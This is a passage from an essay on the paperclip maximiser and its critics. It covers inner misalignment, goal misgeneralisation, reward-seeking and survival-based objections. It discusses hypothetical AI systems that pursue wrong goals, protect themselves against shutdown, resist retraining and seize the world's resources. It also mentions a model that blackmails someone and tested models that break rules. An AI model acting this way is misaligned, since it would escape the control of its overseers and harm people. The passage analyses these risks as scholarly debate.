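Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy and E for the expected value, and "argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity after it largest. In the right-hand part, the network picks the policy that does best by its own objective, the mesa-objective. In the left-hand part, training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the choice of parameters only through the behaviour it leads to, so two networks that behave alike in training score equally well on the base objective even if their mesa-objectives differ.

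Outer misalignment is a gap between what the designers want and the base objective, and inner misalignment is a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. King Midas's problem was outer misalignment, since he got what he specified.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that developers train to find its way through mazes. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which is just what the developers want. But every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so an agent that wants to reach red things earns the same points as one that wants to reach doors. Then somebody puts both agents in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red:

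| | Agent that seeks doors | Agent that seeks red things |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes with red doors | 1 point per maze | 1 point per maze |
| New mazes with blue doors and other red objects | 1 point per maze | 0 points per maze |

The red-seeking agent navigates as well as before but arrives at the wrong thing, which is more worrying than an agent that blunders into walls. Running a million more of the old mazes wouldn't help, because an agent that seeks red and one that seeks the door would both keep getting full marks. Painting some of the training doors blue would help, but only developers who suspect that colour is the problem will think to do it, and the doors may have other features in common.

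*Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022) reports the same pattern in real agents. The agents learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Training on a correct objective can therefore leave an agent competently doing something else. Hubinger and his co-authors classify a system as an optimiser by its internal structure, and the experiment doesn't establish that the agents had a goal in that sense, because a habit of running right would produce much the same behaviour.

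In an example closer to the paperclip maximiser, Hubinger and his co-authors imagine a cleaning robot that comes to want as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans well. In someone's home it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. One reason they give to expect such substitutes is that many objectives usually fit the training data, but only a few of them would go on matching the base objective elsewhere. Another is that a substitute can save computation. A child that dislikes pain just avoids stubbing its toe, whereas a child whose only aim was to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

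### Humans as the example of inner misalignment

Natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes. It produced humans, who make plans to get food, company, sex and status but seldom care how common their genes are. When these wants evolved, acting on them tended to spread the genes. Contraception now lets people satisfy one of them without having children, and many do. Bensinger had used contraception to argue that knowing what one's makers intended need not change what one wants. Here it serves as evidence that selection for one thing can produce a planner that wants something else.

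Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not expect the analogy with evolution to "live up to intense scrutiny", and offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that inner misalignment can happen. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on it much more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their chapter on the subject is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use evolution to answer the intuitive idea that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs.

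Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the obvious objection that humans have billions of children and so have done rather well by evolution's standard. Their response is in the book's online supplement, under the heading *A lot of people want kids*. They point out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. Most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. Births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

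They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, leaves the personality unchanged, and gives a long life free of disease. They expect parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and nearly everyone would eventually take it. If so, people care about children and families, and DNA was only ever incidental. They argue that if an AI cared about friendliness the way humans care about genetic fitness, it would eventually find something that satisfied it as birth control satisfies us, but that was only a pointless imitation of what any human had hoped for.

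The thought experiment is persuasive about what parents want, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes, because the case in which humans abandon their genes altogether depends on a technology that doesn't exist. So far the divergence has been partial, with smaller families in a very large population.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between evolution and training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) answers a related claim, that AI capabilities will suddenly jump ahead as human ones did, but the difference it describes matters here too. An animal takes billions of learning steps in its lifetime, and all of that learning is lost when it dies. Evolution then slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. But developers adjust the trained network itself, which keeps what it has learned. Pope has also argued that evolution couldn't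 have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas human values appear constantly in the text that language models learn from.

Hubinger and his co-authors had noticed part of this in 2019. They wrote that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed, so a human who cared about genes would have needed an innate model of them, which would have taken a lot of information to encode. That explains why evolution produced substitutes such as hunger and pain, but it applies less to a system that can read about what its designers want. Such a system may still learn the wrong goal, since it can have the concept of a door and yet have learned to go to red things.

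*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares training for a particular task to breeding animals. Breeders have a purpose, watch the results, and change what they select for. This seems a fairer picture of what developers do, and dogs are generally friendlier to people than wolves are. But breeding can also produce drives that differ from the breeder's purpose. A sheepdog that has never seen a sheep may try to herd children, because breeders selected for herding and the dog doesn't share the farmer's goal of making money.

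Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and training differ, but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, they argue that love and friendship in humans depended on conditions such as living in hunter-gatherer groups, competing and cooperating, and having to find mates. An AI is trained to solve synthetic problems and imitate human text, so they see no reason for it to acquire the same feelings.

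Much then depends on how far developers can control a system's behaviour. They can penalise bad behaviour that they see, which evolution could never do on purpose, but not behaviour that has not yet become possible. Evolution could not select against the use of contraception when human desires took shape, because contraception was not yet possible. Pope's side can answer that developers can retrain a system within days when something new goes wrong, while evolution needs many generations. That answer holds only as long as the system does not resist retraining.

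### Does a trained system want its reward?

In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical reward when it does well. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, lead author of the power-seeking theorems, denied that a system given enough of this training will want reward above everything else. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

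Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations in the network that led to this, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does and is able to press it itself. Turner sees little reason why it would, since its training has never reinforced going after the button. If the robot cares about putting rubbish away, it can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and that less rubbish would end up in the bin. Bostrom gave the same argument for why a machine keeps its goal, and Turner uses it to argue that one bad goal, getting the button pressed, is unlikely to take hold.

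According to some theorems, certain learning methods end up with the policy that collects the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that these theorems depend on conditions no real agent meets. A real robot that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find some drug extremely rewarding would be bound to take it, even if they had to travel to the other side of the world.

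He also uses the evolution analogy against the simpler fear that systems trained on reward will optimise reward. Selection for genetic fitness did not produce organisms that optimise fitness, so developers who select for reward won't necessarily get systems that optimise it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

Turner limited the essay to one family of training methods and noted that he had not yet worked out what difference starting from a pretrained language model would make. He has since said that it does make a difference. Such a model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that this learning can strengthen. He now considers a reward-seeking system more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary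 training won't produce one spontaneously. He does not think the cheating in recent tests refutes him, because a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about the reward signal itself.

Turner's essay only partly supports the paperclip example. He thinks that agents acquire values connected with what earned them reward in the past, as roughly happened to the agent that seeks red things, so he supports the idea that training can instil a goal other than the one specified. But he describes what training builds as many separate pieces of cognition, each active in its own kind of situation. A machine made of such pieces might put away rubbish in a kitchen and do something quite different in a forest, whereas the paperclip maximiser has a single utility function over the whole universe.

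### From a wrong goal to a single fixed one

The second reading, in which training produced the goal, avoids the objection that the disaster is only a badly written utility function. LeCun's remark about unbelievably stupid designers doesn't apply to designers who wrote the right objective and still got a machine with the wrong goal. Because nobody asked the machine for paperclips, Pinker's complaint that it is too dim to understand a simple request doesn't apply either.

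In exchange, its defenders have to show that a trained network has one goal across all the situations it meets, that it keeps that goal, and that no amount would ever satisfy that goal. Bostrom could stipulate this when he limited his argument for goal stability to machines with an explicit goal structure.

The maze example provides none of this. The agent that seeks red things gets its point and has nothing more to do in that maze. It would be dangerous if its objective were to fill the world with red things, and the training mazes are consistent with both that objective and the modest one. Because many goals fit the training data, a trained goal might be wrong, but it might also be limited. We would need a further reason to expect a goal without limit.

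Defining an optimiser as a system with an explicitly represented objective satisfies Bostrom's condition, but only for systems that meet the definition. Hubinger and colleagues say it is very poorly understood when training produces such systems. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

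MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), whose authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an advanced system would optimise for something fixed partly because pursuing goals is economically useful, and the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that do it. The deeper reason it gives is that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. A system that spent ten years getting rid of malaria would have to notice setbacks, drop methods that fail and keep coming back to the same end. It would therefore be goal-oriented by any behavioural test.

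MIRI's argument is convincing about the ten years of the project but less convincing about what happens afterwards. A system can hold a goal for the length of a project without having a final goal that outlasts every project, so it might then turn to whatever its owners asked for next. Yet a ten-year project may be long enough to cause trouble, because while it lasts the system has the usual reasons to avoid interruption and gather resources. The argument therefore supports concern about long tasks better than it supports the idea of a machine that pursues one goal for ever.

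Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends less on that picture than the example suggests, because a machine with ten worthless goals would have no more reason to spare people's farmland than a machine with one. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they allow that there might be many strange and varied AIs, some of which care about humans a little. They still expect this to go badly. Even in a hopeful version, they say, such AIs would most like to take almost all the resources in the universe for something pointless, while perhaps keeping a few people on a small preserve.

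Their case does need the machine's wants to be large and lasting enough that it would seize control to satisfy them. The evolution analogy offers mixed evidence for this. Few people pursue sex, fame or ice cream without limit, and the supplement itself notes that people rarely maximise their number of offspring, so individual humans are poor evidence that selection produces maximisers. But humans with ordinary, competing and partly satisfiable wants have together turned a large part of the planet's land into farms, greatly harming other species.

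## The objection that goals look arbitrary once survival is removed, 2018 to 2026

The paperclip example assumes that a machine with no interest in its own survival can have a goal, whether programmers wrote that goal or training produced it. Several critics writing since 2018 deny this. They revive Jonas and Rand's view that only something that can perish has anything to aim for, and they use it against Bostrom. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, and they disagree about parts of it.

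1. The goals of living things serve their own continuation.
2. This is what makes a goal the organism's own. The outcome matters to it because its existence depends on such outcomes.
3. The paperclip machine has no such stake. It doesn't produce or maintain itself, and it has nothing to lose.
4. So making paperclips is either its programmers' goal or no goal at all.
5. So the goal looks arbitrary only because the example removes survival, which ties goals to agents. We can't learn from it what a real intelligent agent might want.

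Someone could accept all five steps and still fear the machine, since none of them concerns what it can do. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds a claim about ability that Jonas and Rand never made. He argues that a mind with a single overriding goal would have far too many possibilities to consider and could not act intelligently in the real world.

### Bruiger on tools and agents

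Dan Bruiger's *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018) starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism mainly produces itself, whereas a tool produces something else for its maker's benefit. Bruiger argues that unless an AI produces itself, it has only its programmers' priorities. When people talk about its goals or beliefs, they are attributing to the program meanings that exist in the programmers' minds.

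Three years later, in *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021), Bruiger applied this to Bostrom's two theses. Bostrom treats survival as a means to whatever final goal a machine happens to have. Bruiger argues instead that an agent's only final goal is its own existence and that everything else it pursues ranks below that. On his view, a truly autonomous machine asked to fetch coffee would weigh the request against its own needs and might refuse.

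On this argument, the paperclip machine is either an agent or a tool. If it is an agent, it wants to go on existing, and it will make clips only as far as they help it do so. If it is a tool, the clips are somebody else's goal. Either way, it isn't the machine Bostrom asked his readers to imagine, which wants paperclips for their own sake.

The objection depends partly on how one defines intelligence. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, says that in biological terms it is the ability to survive, which makes every living thing intelligent. By this definition, a machine that out-planned every human for a year and then broke down might not be intelligent, but it could still have much of the planning skill that Bostrom had in mind.

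Bruiger also disputes the argument that a machine will protect itself for the sake of its goal. He says a machine can have a goal without the further goal of letting nothing stand in its way. In his view, programmers would have to add this "meta-goal" of optimising, and a machine with no concept of its own existence won't protect itself unless they tell it to. This is true of Deep Blue, which had no representation of its plug. But the maximiser in the ten-day example protected itself without being told to, because that led to more clips. So anyone who builds a maximiser that can represent its own shutdown has already supplied what Bruiger says is missing. He is still right that a machine can have a goal without being a maximiser, and he leaves open whether programs that rewrite themselves might become optimisers on their own.

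Bruiger concedes that there could be an environmental and existential catastrophe if people gave Deep Blue unlimited resources and commanded it to improve its chess by taking over the internet or endlessly copying itself, but he says "it would be an insane human decision, not Deep Blue's". Bostrom could agree about who is to blame, since the disaster in his story also begins with a human mistake. In his earlier essay, Bruiger had gone further and warned that technology able to improve and copy itself could take over the world without ever becoming sentient. He therefore uses the survival objection to argue that people should build only limited tools and never artificial agents, not to claim that self-improving, self-copying machines are safe.

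### Jaeger on living and algorithmic systems

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), by Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher of biology in Vienna, gives a fuller account of why organisms have goals and programs don't. It describes three differences between them.

The first is autopoiesis. A cell's primary goal is to keep producing itself, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's instructions, data and objective all come from outside. He says that even a language model has a task that people set for it, however abstract, such as finding patterns in text to complete phrases.

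The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the nearest equivalents of software and hardware produce each other, since genes code for enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes. Jaeger also takes up Jonas's point that a machine, unlike an organism, can stop running and still exist.

For the third, Jaeger borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. A program's world is small. It consists of code, data and one fixed way of describing them, so every problem in it has a definite start, end and set of possible steps. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they must work out what a problem is before they can solve it. To do that, they must tell what is relevant. Jaeger thinks nothing is relevant to a program, because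 it doesn't need anything.

Jaeger accepts that programs beat humans at chess, go and other well-defined tasks. Turning the Earth into paperclips is not well defined, so if only organisms can cope with a large world of ill-defined problems, the paperclip maximiser is not much of a threat. But Jaeger also says no program can handle ambiguity or common sense, and language models now carry out many vague requests as people intend them. To do this, they must have some way to separate relevant from irrelevant considerations. Jaeger could answer that they merely imitate the sense of relevance of the living people who wrote their training text. Even if he is right, an imitated sense of relevance could still guide a dangerous plan.

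### An ant on a tent

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a 2025 book by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argues against the idea that intelligence maximises anything. He imagines an ant walking on a tent. Height represents how well the ant is doing, and the edges pegged to the ground represent the many ways it can die, such as starving, freezing or drying out. Eating takes a hungry ant uphill, but if it keeps eating long after it is full, it passes the top, heads down the other side and eventually bursts.

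The edges are real, but he thinks the shape of the tent between them is largely arbitrary. As long as the ant stays off the ground, evolution barely constrains where it wanders. A cleverer animal sees the edges more clearly, so it has more room to move.

He also argues that people's preferences are not always transitive, though a utility function requires them to be. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed this in 1969, and compared the people in his experiments to a car buyer. The buyer starts with the basic model at $2,089, adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and continues until the car costs $2,593, because each extra seems worth its price. But the buyer prefers the basic car after seeing that the extras total $504. To represent these choices, a utility function would have to give each car a higher number than the one before, and the first a higher number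 than the last, which is impossible.

This is good evidence that people are not maximisers, but it leaves open whether someone could build one. A program that calculates a number for each option and picks the largest won't have circular preferences just because people do. Agüera y Arcas accepts that if intelligence were the relentless maximisation of some quantity, the fear of extinction would be justified. He denies that intelligence works this way, because every intelligence he knows of involves many competing values.

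He also points out that nothing in a living system grows without limit. His example is the human population, which he says has grown exponentially for ten thousand years and must eventually stop. In the same chapter he describes how human activity has upset the planet's climate. A paperclip maximiser would also have to stop when it ran out of matter it could reach, but the people in Bostrom's story die long before that.

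The tent metaphor is also hard to reconcile with Bruiger's version of the objection. If survival only sets limits on what an agent does, an agent that keeps itself alive can spend its time on almost anything, including making paperclips. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, restricted to agents that survive.

### Heylighen on proxies and the frame problem

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, begins with the example of an animal tasting a bitter berry. An animal that swallowed everything would soon eat something poisonous, but most animals spit out bitter fruit. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this vicarious selectors, because taste filters out dangerous food in place of natural selection, which would eliminate the animal that ate it. Bitterness is a proxy for danger, much as a utility function is a proxy for what its designers want.

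Such proxies can fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Heylighen argues that evolution dealt with this by adding more proxies. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can see the bush and imagine the pain avoids touching it. Humans also have learned beliefs and social norms. The organism doesn't combine all these proxies into one score. They often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this makes organisms more adaptable. For example, if a twig cracks, fear may make an approaching animal flee.

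Language models have no comparable history. People select technologies for being useful, so Heylighen expects models to please their users, often too much, and sees no reason for them to compete with anyone for power. If the electricity failed, a model would simply stop, and it would do nothing to restore the supply. He calls such systems "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others. He does think that they acquire preferences from human text and from people's feedback on their answers, and he uses this in his argument against the orthogonality thesis:

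1. In any realistic situation there are far more possible courses of action than any computer could examine.
2. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly all of them and attend at once to the relevant ones.
3. Values make this possible by marking what is worth attending to. Organisms got theirs from evolution, and language models got theirs from human writing.
4. A machine that judged everything by a single utility function would reject all other values, and so would have to search through the possibilities one by one.
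5. So no machine can combine great intelligence with paperclips as its only value.

The difficulty described in the first two steps is one version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Heylighen illustrates it with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Language is worse. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

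He argues that a paperclip maximiser would face an even worse problem, because it would have to remove every obstacle to its plans. The list of obstacles would be endless, including hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, computer viruses and sunspots. The maximiser would need a strategy for each, and the strategies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but allows rust, and replacing the metal with concrete brings concrete rot.

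A language model avoids all this because it continues a text in a plausible way. If someone asked a very capable one to design a system that maximises paperclip production, Heylighen expects its answer to cover machinery, materials and perhaps new molecular techniques. Even if those techniques could turn living tissue into clips, he puts the probability that the model would suggest using people at zero, because nothing in its training text, except perhaps commentary on Bostrom, makes this a plausible next step.

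If this argument works, it is a stronger objection to Bostrom's position than the argument about who owns a goal. The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, so evidence about today's language models can't refute it, but a proof that a single-minded machine could never become very intelligent would.

### Do living things want only to survive?

People regularly act against their own survival. Hunger strikers starve for a cause, and parents run into burning houses. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice benefits offspring, relatives or others of the same species, which natural selection can favour. Suicide doesn't fit this explanation, but he points out that overcoming the instinct to live takes considerable effort. Bruiger allows that people sometimes pursue goals contrary to their final goal as organisms because they can think abstractly, but he thinks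 the needs of the body still drive most of what they do.

Both replies weaken the position they are meant to defend. If self-sacrifice for relatives counts as serving the goal, the goal is no longer the individual's own survival. And if people can knowingly pursue something that will kill them, survival can't be the only possible final goal, even if it is usually the strongest.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Freestone gives another reason for putting survival first, arguing that anything that fails to keep itself going will disappear before it can achieve much else. A paperclip maximiser therefore "had better put self-preservation before paperclips". Omohundro and Bostrom would agree with this much, but Freestone adds that the machine will make clips only if doing so somehow helps it survive. As in Rand's argument, this doesn't follow, because a precondition for pursuing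 a goal need not be the reason for pursuing it.

Freestone also lists cases that count against this. Some parasites are so virulent that they kill off their hosts and die out. A machine with no drive to survive might quickly gain immense power, destroy humanity, and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. The machine would have failed by Freestone's standard, but too late to prevent human extinction.

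A further problem is that survival may itself be a contingent goal. Natural selection explains why most animals alive today try to stay alive, since those that didn't left few descendants, but it doesn't show that an agent must want to survive in order to want anything else. An animal born without any aversion to danger or death could still chase food, court a mate and defend a nest. It would probably die young, but until then it would have goals. Evolution gave animals the drive to survive without their choosing it, much as programmers might give a machine the goal of making paperclips.

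The objectors can reply that a machine that stops making clips is still a machine, whereas an organism that stops maintaining itself soon no longer exists. Self-maintenance is therefore part of being an organism, and evolution could not have replaced it with something else. This seems right about metabolism, but metabolism is not a final goal in the sense that making paperclips is for Bostrom's machine. The body of a person in a deep coma goes on replacing its cells although the person isn't pursuing anything, and a hunger striker pursues a goal that harms the body. Self-maintenance and the pursuit of goals usually occur together in animals, but these cases suggest that neither is the source of the other.

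### Whose goal is it?

According to the fourth step, the paperclip goal belongs to the programmers or is no goal at all. Trained systems make this less clear. If the agents that ran past the coin in the video game had a goal, it wasn't the one their developers intended. Bruiger noticed this difficulty in 2018. He placed neural networks in an "ambiguous zone" between tools and agents, because nobody specifies what goes on inside them, and he urged caution.

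The objectors can attribute those agents' behaviour to habit, but that explanation is less plausible when behaviour is more flexible. A machine that found new suppliers when its wire ran out and rebuilt its factory after a flood would pass the same test as the robot that regathers its scattered stones. Anyone who wants to predict what the machine will do next has to ask what would lead to more clips, even if they refuse to call this a goal.

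This kind of behaviour is enough to make a machine dangerous, as it is for the torpedo. The objectors' best answer is that the behaviour would be fragile in a machine with no stake in its own survival. Heylighen's model, for example, does nothing when its electricity fails, and a machine that let its power fail would not threaten anyone for long.

A paperclip maximiser, however, would have a reason to install a generator, since it would make fewer clips if the power failed. The objectors think that an agent first has a stake in existing and then acquires goals that serve that stake. But their account of how organisms came to have goals doesn't rule out the reverse order, in which an agent starts with a goal and acquires a stake in existing because it must exist to pursue that goal. Experiments would have to show whether any actual system behaves this way.

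### Playing chess without examining every game

Heylighen's figure for chess is about right, but programs have played better than any human for many years without examining anything like that number of games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, began with only the rules and played against itself. A neural network learned from the results to estimate which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win from a given position. The program used those estimates to search only a small part of the possibilities.

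Looking ahead ten moves with 30 options per move gives about 590 trillion sequences. If the network can narrow the options to three per move, there are 59,049.

Most importantly for Heylighen's argument, AlphaZero learned what was relevant from a single score, which depended only on whether it won, drew or lost, and not from evolution or human writing. The score could have been different. In one version of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins, and a program trained on that score would learn to treat an undefended queen as an opportunity to give it away. The fourth step of Heylighen's argument is therefore false as a general claim, because a system can develop many specialised ways of judging what matters that all serve one arbitrary goal.

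His figures do show that no machine could guarantee it had found the best possible plan. But Yudkowsky's definition of a paperclip maximiser allows for a machine of limited powers, which would need neither that guarantee nor a complete list of obstacles. Railway companies have built lines across continents without such a list, by dealing with the likely problems and repairing what broke.

Heylighen replies, with good reason, that chess is a closed world. He agrees that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. AlphaZero could play millions of games, each with a clear result, and lose as many as it needed to, but a machine can't practise converting the Earth into paperclips millions of times. On this view, learning from what humans have written is the only known way to get a sense of relevance broad enough for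 the open world, and a system that learns this way picks up human values along with human knowledge.

This is the strongest part of his case, and it may describe today's language models fairly well, but two of his own remarks weaken it. He writes that a model trying to save a user from dismissal might look for incriminating information and blackmail the user's boss, and that developers need guardrails to prevent this. But if a model can arrive at blackmail as a step towards a harmless goal, its training text doesn't keep unethical means out of its plans, and it is hard to see how he can put the probability of the paperclip plan at exactly zero. He also thinks it highly unlikely that the text would include plans for murder or theft. Crime novels, court reports and histories of war contain many such plans, usually with disapproval, and a reader can learn how a crime works without approving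 of it. In the British tests, models broke rules they could state, which is further evidence against him.

Heylighen's other remark concerns a developer who forces a language model to maximise one quantity. He predicts that the model would look for loopholes and cause a disaster like King Midas's, but also that it would become less creative and less intelligent and sink into endless search. Both could happen only if the machine was competent enough to do serious damage but not to take over the world. The limit of its competence would depend on how much of its broad knowledge it kept under such training, which can't be determined by calculating the number of possible chess games.

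He argues that open-ended problems are harder for machines, citing early findings from 2026 that AI agents do significantly worse than humans at open-ended research, even with plenty of computing power. These findings may support his doubts about how powerful AI will soon become, but they don't support his argument about goals. The agents are built on language models, which already have the humanlike sense of relevance he recommends, so a lack of it can't explain their results.

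### What survival does for a living thing's goals

The last step of the objection is that the paperclip goal is arbitrary because the survival motive was removed. One way to test this is to consider an agent that has the motive. A stamp collector has a normal desire to live, but wanting a complete set of Victorian stamps is still arbitrary, in the sense that someone equally intelligent and equally fond of life might not care about stamps at all. Similarly, giving the paperclip machine a survival motive would add a second goal and leave the first as arbitrary as before.

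The objectors can answer that the stamp collector's hobby probably draws on curiosity, pleasure in order and a wish to impress other collectors, all of which have an evolutionary history. More importantly, hunger, tiredness and affection for other people interrupt the collecting, and each of them can be satisfied for a while. Agüera y Arcas makes this point about the simplest organisms, for which food is good until they are full and rest is good until they are too hungry. Heylighen also makes it, saying that competing concerns hold extreme solutions in check.

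This is a better objection than the one about whose goal it is. It suggests that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser differs from living things mainly because nothing else restrains its one want, and much less because that want is strange. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence in general tends towards single-mindedness, but not a reason to think a single-minded machine is impossible. Designers who wanted a machine to have competing concerns could try to include them without making it care about its own survival.

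A concern for its own life would not make the machine safer either. Bruiger thinks a machine whose final goal is its own existence would form its own values and might be impossible to control, and he advises against building one. Heylighen dismisses the fear that present language models will turn on humanity, but makes an exception for future agents that can copy themselves. If such agents varied and those best at copying themselves spread, selection could give them the drive to survive that he says today's models lack. They might then compete with people for electricity.

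## Whether the paperclip goal would last under reflection and competition, 2020 to 2026

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a machine whose final goal is paperclips would generally keep that goal, because it would judge any change of goal by the number of paperclips the change led to. Since 2020, critics have described two ways the machine could still lose the goal. It might think about the goal and find it senseless, or competition with other machines might force it to give the goal up.

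### Totschnig on what a goal means and why anyone should have it

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls Bostrom's reasoning "the finality argument" and rejects it. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work out for itself how to carry out a task, such as driving to an address. Philosophers since Kant have usually meant something stronger, the ability to choose one's own goals. Totschnig thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world could have this ability, because its goal would depend on that understanding in two ways.

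The machine's beliefs would affect what it took the goal to mean. Petersen had asked whether something still counts as a paperclip once there is no paper left, but he accepted that a precise technical template might avoid the problem. Totschnig doubts that any template is fixed for good. A template that gives lengths in millimetres relies on the definition of the metre, the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If physicists turned out to be confused about light or time, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal. We would be in the same position if someone had left us instructions to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

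This is a good reason to expect some drift in the goals of a machine that learns, but a weaker reason to expect much drift in a paperclip goal. Physicists have drastically changed their account of matter and time since people began using paperclips, without affecting people's ability to recognise them. Drift wouldn't necessarily make the machine less dangerous either, since the machine might come to count more things as paperclips.

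Totschnig thinks his other argument, about whether the machine would consider the goal valid, is incontrovertible. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are.
2. It would therefore know that a goal has force only if it serves some higher value or principle.
3. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in the light of values it recognised.
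4. So it would not pursue just any goal that people gave it.

The problem with the second step is that if every goal needs a higher value behind it, that value presumably needs another, and the justification has to stop somewhere. It stops at a final goal. The machine could know that nothing justifies making paperclips, but this would give it a reason to stop making them only if it already cared about having justified goals. Totschnig holds that the machine would change its goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. This is least convincing for the agent's own will, since a paperclip maximiser's will is to make paperclips.

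He concludes that the fear of a paperclip machine is unfounded, but so is the hope of keeping a superintelligence under control. His arguments support the second conclusion better than the first. If nobody can predict which values the machine will find, those values could be as bad for people as the paperclip goal.

### Can a machine question its means but not its end?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse Bostrom and others of using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case for worrying about human extinction as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence,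 the skill at finding means to ends that Bostrom had in mind. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do, while one with only instrumental intelligence would stay inside the problem people gave it.

Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a program that can look beyond the board to find bribes would stop before asking whether it should be trying to win.

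The line does follow a principle, though. Bribery, the off switch and killing humans all affect the program's chances of winning. Looking beyond the board gives the program more ways to improve those chances, but doesn't by itself give it a different goal. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battlefield changes and may decide to lose a battle. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, so she too is revising a means.

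Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent Go program could have all these thoughts, in the sense that it could consider whether they are true, but it might not accept them. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought the program supposedly cannot have is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means games won, this is false, because killing everyone without affecting the number of wins has a utility of exactly zero. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the program can agree that the killing would be bad by that measure and carry on anyway, since it cares only about Go.

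The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser keeps its goal, but we still cannot tell from the paperclips a machine has made so far whether it will one day stop.

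Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The assumption would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. People might not be safe even if all three claims were true. Bostrom had considered that the true morality might be to maximise pleasure, in which case the machine might replace human brains with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

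Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental machine could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, though they would not call it superintelligent. The paperclip machine fits this description quite well, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call it superintelligent.

### A mountain of paperclips

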